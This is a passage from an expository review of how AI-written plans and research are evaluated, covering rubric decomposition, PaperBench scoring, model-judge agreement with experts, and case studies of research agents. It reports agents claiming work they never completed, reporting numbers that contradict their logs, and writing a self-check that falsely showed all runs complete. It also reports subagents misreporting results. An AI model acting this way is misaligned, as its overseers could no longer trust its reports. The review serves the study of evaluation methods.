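The judge of a step then needs only the situation just before it, not the full plan. Before step 4, the district has $7,000 left for a test that costs $12,000, so the judge would reject the step. The judge of step 5 would see that all 40 schools know the methods and that there are no starting scores. Moving the workshop to after the test would keep the comparison fair, so the workshop's only faults were its cost and its place in the plan.

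The missing permission and the question of lasting gains would not show up, because the description of the situation contains only what somebody thought to track. A checklist of the district's rules would catch the missing permission, but to notice the problem with lasting gains, someone has to compare the complete plan with the decision the district needs to make.

### Programs that check plans

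When a problem is precise enough, a program can track the situation from step to step. The checker in *LexiCon* (2025), a benchmark of planning problems with constraints over time, applies a plan's actions in order and rejects the plan if it hasn't reached the goal by the end. It also compares the plan's length with that of the best possible plan. If a model words an action incorrectly, the checker replaces it with the permitted action whose spelling is closest. This could turn a wrong action into a right one, much as a splitter can accidentally repair a faulty proof.

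When several AI agents write separate parts of a plan, both the parts and the merged plan need checking. One subplan may break a rule, for instance by using mismatched types of transport, and subplans that each follow the rules can still exceed the total budget when merged. The system described in *Decompose, Plan in Parallel, and Merge* (2025) therefore checks each subplan, checks again during merging, and sends any violations back to the model for another attempt.

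Some constraints are too vague for a program to check. In *U-Define* (2026), users sort constraints into hard and soft. A model checker, a program that tests a plan against formal rules, lists the hard constraints that the plan breaks. A language model rates how well the plan meets the soft constraints and explains its ratings. For the school district, the $50,000 limit would be a hard constraint, and a wish to avoid burdening teachers would be a soft one.

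Splitting a task can also leave too few steps for each part. *VReAct* (2026) reports a pilot study in which an AI agent had 12 steps to answer a question. A plan with four subtasks left three steps for each, just enough to find a document, read it and finish. If a search failed, the agent had no steps left to try another. One of the 12 runs with a plan gave the right answer, compared with 12 of the 15 runs without one. The runs came from several versions of the system, so other differences may explain part of the gap.

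In one version, a model judge reviewed plans before the agent used them and rejected all five. The rejections may have been correct, since the plans did badly in other runs, but they don't show whether the judge can recognise a good plan.

### Language models as judges of plans

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) compares a model judge's verdicts with the researchers' on single steps and whole tasks. The two agreed in 41 of 50 cases on whether a step had achieved its intended result, and in 43 of 50 on whether the agent had completed the task. That difference is too small to favour either approach. The judge also assessed what agents had already done, which is easier than predicting whether a plan will work.

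The same study looks for missing steps by labeling each step of a human-written plan as matched, partly matched or missing in the model's plan. This catches omissions for the same reason that splitting the reference answer did in Zhang's experiment, but it requires someone to have already written a good plan.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment, which used item-by-item grades to train a model to write research plans. A language model read published papers and extracted from each a research goal and ten things that a good plan for that goal should include. A grader then checked each new plan against the ten items for its goal. It counted an item as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, which covered matters such as cost and consistency with the overall plan. The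 reward was the share of satisfied items, with a penalty for plans over 750 words, because longer plans tend to satisfy more items.

Twenty-five machine learning experts compared the trained model's plans for 100 research goals with the original model's. Three experts assessed each pair of plans, with 45 minutes for each assessment.

| Question | Experts preferring the trained model's plan (%) |
|---|---|
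| Which is more useful overall? | 70.0 |
| Which better addresses the requirements? | 77.1 |
| Which proposes the more thorough investigation? | 72.5 |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4 |
| Which makes it clearer what to do? | 43.7 |
| Which is more feasible, with less unnecessary complexity? | 36.4 |

Training on separate items therefore produced plans that experts usually preferred when judging each plan as a whole, which is good evidence for decomposition. But the plans also became more complicated. A likely reason is that an extra step can satisfy another item while the burden it adds seems reasonable on its own, as with the workshop in the school district's plan.

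Goel and colleagues blame the grader, a fairly small model that was poor at judging cost. It rated the plans as increasingly cost-efficient during training, while the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet, using the same items and guidelines, rated them less cost-efficient. A better grader could therefore detect at least some of the problem while still grading item by item.

Reading whole plans didn't make model judges reliable either. A jury of three stronger models followed the same instructions as the experts, and the kappa between its majority verdicts and the experts' consensus was 0.297, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This result doesn't show whether item-by-item verdicts would have matched the experts better.

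The way a benchmark combines its items can also hide a serious gap. *Idea2Plan* (2025) scores research plans with yes-or-no questions in five sections, then averages the section scores. A plan that satisfied every question in four sections and none in the fifth would get 80%, even if the other four depended on something the fifth covered.

Sometimes the rubric items themselves don't capture what matters. *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025) compares AI systems that design teaching activities. A model judge using detailed rubrics found only small differences between the systems, at most 7% of the scale. Expert teachers described clear differences in creativity and usefulness in their written comments, but their numerical ratings were inconclusive, so replacing the model judge with a person would not have solved the problem.

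### Research questions with narrow answers

Some questions about a research paper are nearly as easy to separate as ordinary facts. A judge can compare a citation with the work it cites or a reported number with the experiment's log, or run the code to see whether it works. In each case, someone can identify the relevant evidence in advance.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such checks can find. Scientists, most of them connected with US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and set conditions for success. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15 problems, producing 135 papers, which a model judge examined together with their code and logs. The judge found that 90 papers did not match their code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. A judge can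 find these faults without deciding whether the research is interesting.

Checks become less certain when an item involves judgement. *SA-Bench* (2026) splits a published paper into claims and scores how fully an AI-written program implements each one. In a manual check of 200 claims, the model judge's score matched the human assessment about 87% of the time. Many disagreements were about whether the program lacked a core mechanism or implemented it incompletely.

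Other questions depend on the whole paper or on knowledge outside it. A judge can't decide whether a design answers the research question without knowing the question, the data and the possible alternative explanations. Novelty depends on everything other people have published. A judge also needs to know both what the experiments showed and what else they could have shown to decide whether a conclusion follows.

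*RubricAtlas* (2026) treats completeness and argument quality differently for this reason. It uses expert reports to list the analyses that a particular type of report should contain, then checks which ones an AI-written report lacks. It leaves argument validity out of any combined score because its general rules for judging arguments need further validation.

A checklist can reveal omissions only if it comes from a source other than the work being checked. In one example from Lee and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of methods at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check for missing experiments against that schedule. The program reported that all 41 runs were complete, although the agent had never scheduled four of the planned runs. Comparing the results with the original plan would have revealed the missing runs.

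### How PaperBench grades a replication

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, is the best-known system for grading research in parts. It tests whether AI agents can replicate the main results of 20 machine learning papers without using the original code. Each paper has a tree-shaped rubric. The top requirement is that the submission has reproduced the paper's core contributions, the branches divide this into smaller requirements, and the leaves are requirements that a judge can mark as pass or fail.

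The team wrote each rubric with one of the paper's original authors and kept splitting until an expert familiar with the paper could check a leaf in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves in total, ranging from 69 for one paper to 1,963 for another. There are three types:

- Code development leaves ask whether the code correctly implements something.
- Execution leaves ask whether a particular experiment ran.
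- Result match leaves ask whether the outcome agrees with the paper.

Before grading, PaperBench runs the submission on a fresh machine, so an agent can't get credit just by copying the paper's numbers into a file. The judge then considers one leaf at a time, but it also sees the paper, the earlier requirements in the tree and the most relevant files. This gives it far more context than Ought's judges had.

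Every leaf scores 1 or 0. A higher node $v$ gets the weighted average of the nodes directly below it:

$$S(v)=\frac{\sum_c w_cS(c)}{\sum_c w_c},$$

where $c$ runs over those nodes and $w_c$ is the weight that the rubric's writers gave to each one. Because weights apply only among neighbours on the same branch, dividing a requirement into more leaves doesn't make it count for more. This avoids a weakness of FActScore, in which a sentence gains weight when the splitter makes more claims from it.

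To test the model judge, the researchers graded partial replications of five papers by hand. OpenAI's o3-mini reached an F1 of 0.83 against these grades, compared with 0.49 for random grading. It scored highest when judging whether results matched (0.94) and lowest when judging whether code was correct (0.72), as one would expect, since comparing two results is a narrower task than understanding a program.

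The judge cost about $66 per submission. An expert would need roughly 12 hours, or $1,200 at the hourly rate Starace and colleagues assume. A stronger model, o1, scored 0.84 but cost $830.

### What the weighted sum assumes

A weighted average treats the value of each requirement as fixed, whatever happens to the others. Suppose a paper has two contributions with weights 2 and 1. The rubric for the more important one has leaves for the code, the execution and the result, with weights 1, 1 and 2. The other has leaves for the code and the result, with equal weights. If an agent writes correct code for both but never runs an experiment, it scores

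$$\frac{2\times\frac14+1\times\frac12}{3}=\frac13.$$

The agent gets 33% without reproducing any of the results because the researchers wanted to measure partial progress, which includes writing correct code. The score does not mean that a third of the paper's findings hold up.

The actual results show the same pattern. The best agent in the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0% overall. It earned 35.4% of the available credit for code, 1.8% for execution and 0.7% for matching results. The agents date from early 2025 and newer ones may do much better, but their overall scores would be ambiguous in the same way.

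Relying on the average also means assuming that the leaves cover everything that matters. Starace and colleagues designed the trees so that satisfying every requirement below a node would satisfy the node too. If they succeeded, a score of 100% means a complete replication. At 90%, the missing part could be a minor setting or the comparison that supports the main conclusion. They also note that the order of the requirements roughly reflects their dependencies, but doesn't show exactly which earlier requirements a later one needs. They suggest adding those links in future rubrics, which would make the trees more like formal proofs.

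Lee and colleagues use a stricter, weakest-link rule that counts a paper as valid only if it passes every item. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best of their nine agents, passed 97.8% of the items on honesty and reliability and 83.6% of those on the research itself. But none of the 135 papers was valid, so all nine agents scored zero. An average would have made the best agent look close to success.

Some failures were fairly minor. For example, 128 papers came with inadequate files or records, which a scientist might forgive if the research were excellent. But the strict rule was not the only reason for the poor results. Even when a paper could fail a tenth of the items on scientific success and still meet the standard, only four of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers did.

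GPT-6 Astra also judged the papers, and models tend to overrate work whose mistakes resemble their own. So its lead over the other agents is less certain than the finding that no paper passed.

### Rubric scores and experts' opinions of long reports

Several groups have compared rubric scores with experts' opinions of long AI-written research reports. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), three experts rated 72 reports by six agents for breadth, depth and overall quality. The benchmark's scores ranked the reports similarly, with Spearman correlations of 0.777 to 0.833, where 1 means identical rankings. The Kendall correlations were 0.696 to 0.751, which means that, ignoring ties, the scores put about 85% to 88% of pairs of reports in the same order as the experts did.

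That is good enough for comparing systems, especially over many reports. But a supervisor deciding whether to trust a single report needs more, because a report can be better than its competitors and still reach a false conclusion.

*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) reported lower agreement, but on a harder test. Experts ranked three reports on each question, and the automatic ranking exactly matched theirs 61.11% of the time, compared with about 17% expected from random ordering. The researchers had adjusted the judge's instructions to bring its scores closer to experts' scores, so agreement may be somewhat lower on new kinds of reports.

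Other studies compare verdicts on single items, which is less informative about the whole report. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five people reviewed a model judge's scores and explanations on 254 items, and all five found 88.6% of them reasonable. But finding someone else's explanation reasonable is easier than reaching the same verdict independently. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which has 2,593 items, compares human verdicts with those of model judges and reports F1 scores of 0.72 to 0.76 for pass-or-fail grading. With a third option for partial credit, the scores fell to between 0.53 and 0.57.

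Pass-or-fail items are easier to judge consistently, but they remove distinctions that a reader may care about. A report that mentions a risk in passing and one that analyses it carefully could both pass an item that requires the report to cover that risk.

Even experts' opinions take a long time to collect. In *DEER* (2025), an expert took 1.5 hours on average to evaluate a report. This is one reason researchers want automatic scores, and one reason they test those scores on so few reports.

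### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a more demanding expert review. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished machine learning papers to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for its own model use and additional computing power for experiments. The people who had spent months on the same questions then reviewed its papers as they would for a leading conference.

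One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how developers can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data that TabPFN, a model for tables, was built to handle. The agents did all the engineering the research required. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code that reproduced every reported result. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign in the final papers that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. In five cases a subordinate agent had misreported something, but the main agent caught each one.

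A checker that looked only at whether the code ran and the numbers matched would therefore have found little wrong. The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6. They objected to the choice of data and experiments, the lack of an important new contribution, conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, and writing that was very hard to understand.

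The TabPFN paper had the clearest problem with its conclusion. The agent tried several ways to detect a change in the data from the model's internal signals. When these failed, the agent argued that no such method could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap, a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The conclusion would be unjustified even if the paper reported every failed experiment accurately.

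Poor early choices weakened the persona paper. David Africa, a reviewer, called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agent had tested its ideas on a few hand-picked character traits and a small set of training data. It had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

AI reviewers also read the agents' complete papers. Across 15 rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the flaws that the human reviewers later raised. But it listed the fatal ones alongside many minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the research. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient outside reviewer that had recommended accepting early drafts.

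Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. The new agent improved on the earlier one by using a real dataset in which the data had changed, but again its experiments were too small and it made no new contribution.

With only two research questions, the study can't show how often agents would fail. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have favoured their own approach to the questions. Both papers were bad, so the AI reviewer's repeated rejections don't show that it would recognise a good one. Still, the study gives a clear example of work that passed most narrow checks but failed for reasons that only emerged when someone considered the research as a whole.

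### Letting an expert write the questions

The strongest argument for decomposition is that the judges of the parts don't have to understand the whole if the person who wrote the rubric did. In PaperBench, the researchers whose papers were being replicated knew which experiments mattered and where a replication could go wrong. They put that knowledge into the rubric's requirements and weights, so a much cheaper judge could apply it to any number of submissions.

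*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports similar results for exams. A strong model turned each exam into a rubric once, and small models then gave the same scores as the most expensive ones. The choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges disagreed more. This is encouraging for anyone who has to rely on weak judges, but most of the benefit came from having the official answer, which new research doesn't have.

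Judging items separately can also reduce halo effects, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the marks on others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites evidence of halo effects in people and of related effects in model judges. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, points out that separate verdicts also show an author what to fix, which a single score can't do.

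Some evidence also counts against separate verdicts. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) cites several studies in which model judges agreed better with people when the models gave one overall judgement instead of several. As judges improve, the task may also need less splitting. Starace and colleagues had their judge grade whole branches of a rubric tree at once. On one submission, this cut the cost tenfold and hardly changed the score, but in other cases it worked poorly.

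Writing a good rubric is hard even for finished research. Each PaperBench rubric took several weeks, and the team had difficulty training others to write them. For research not yet done, the writer also has to anticipate what might go wrong. The scientists who worked with Lee and colleagues did this by stating necessary conditions before the agents started. The reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study could have required tests on real data instead of artificial examples, but they would have struggled to list every bizarre choice an agent might make.

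### A final judge who sees both

A final judge could cover what the rubric missed by reading the complete work along with the verdicts on its parts. It could reject the work even if every part had passed, or accept it despite a failed item that didn't affect the conclusion. The successful methods for checking proofs already combine checks of the parts with a reading of the whole, and this could work for plans too. In the school district's case, separate judges could check costs and requirements, and the final judge could assess whether the district would learn what it needs to know from the study.

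More verdicts don't always help. In Zhang's test with incomplete answers, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 97.5% accuracy, when it only looked for the reference's claims in the answer. Its accuracy fell to 90.0% when it also listed the answer's own claims. Those claims were mostly correct, and checking them may have made the judge more likely to miss the omissions. GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite showed the same pattern.

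A final judge therefore has to decide which verdicts matter, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed to do this. In the TabPFN run, the agent's own reviewer noted that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not prove that no such method could work. This was essentially Nguyen's main objection, and a supervisor could confirm it without knowing much about the subject. But the agent treated it as one complaint among many and kept the conclusion.
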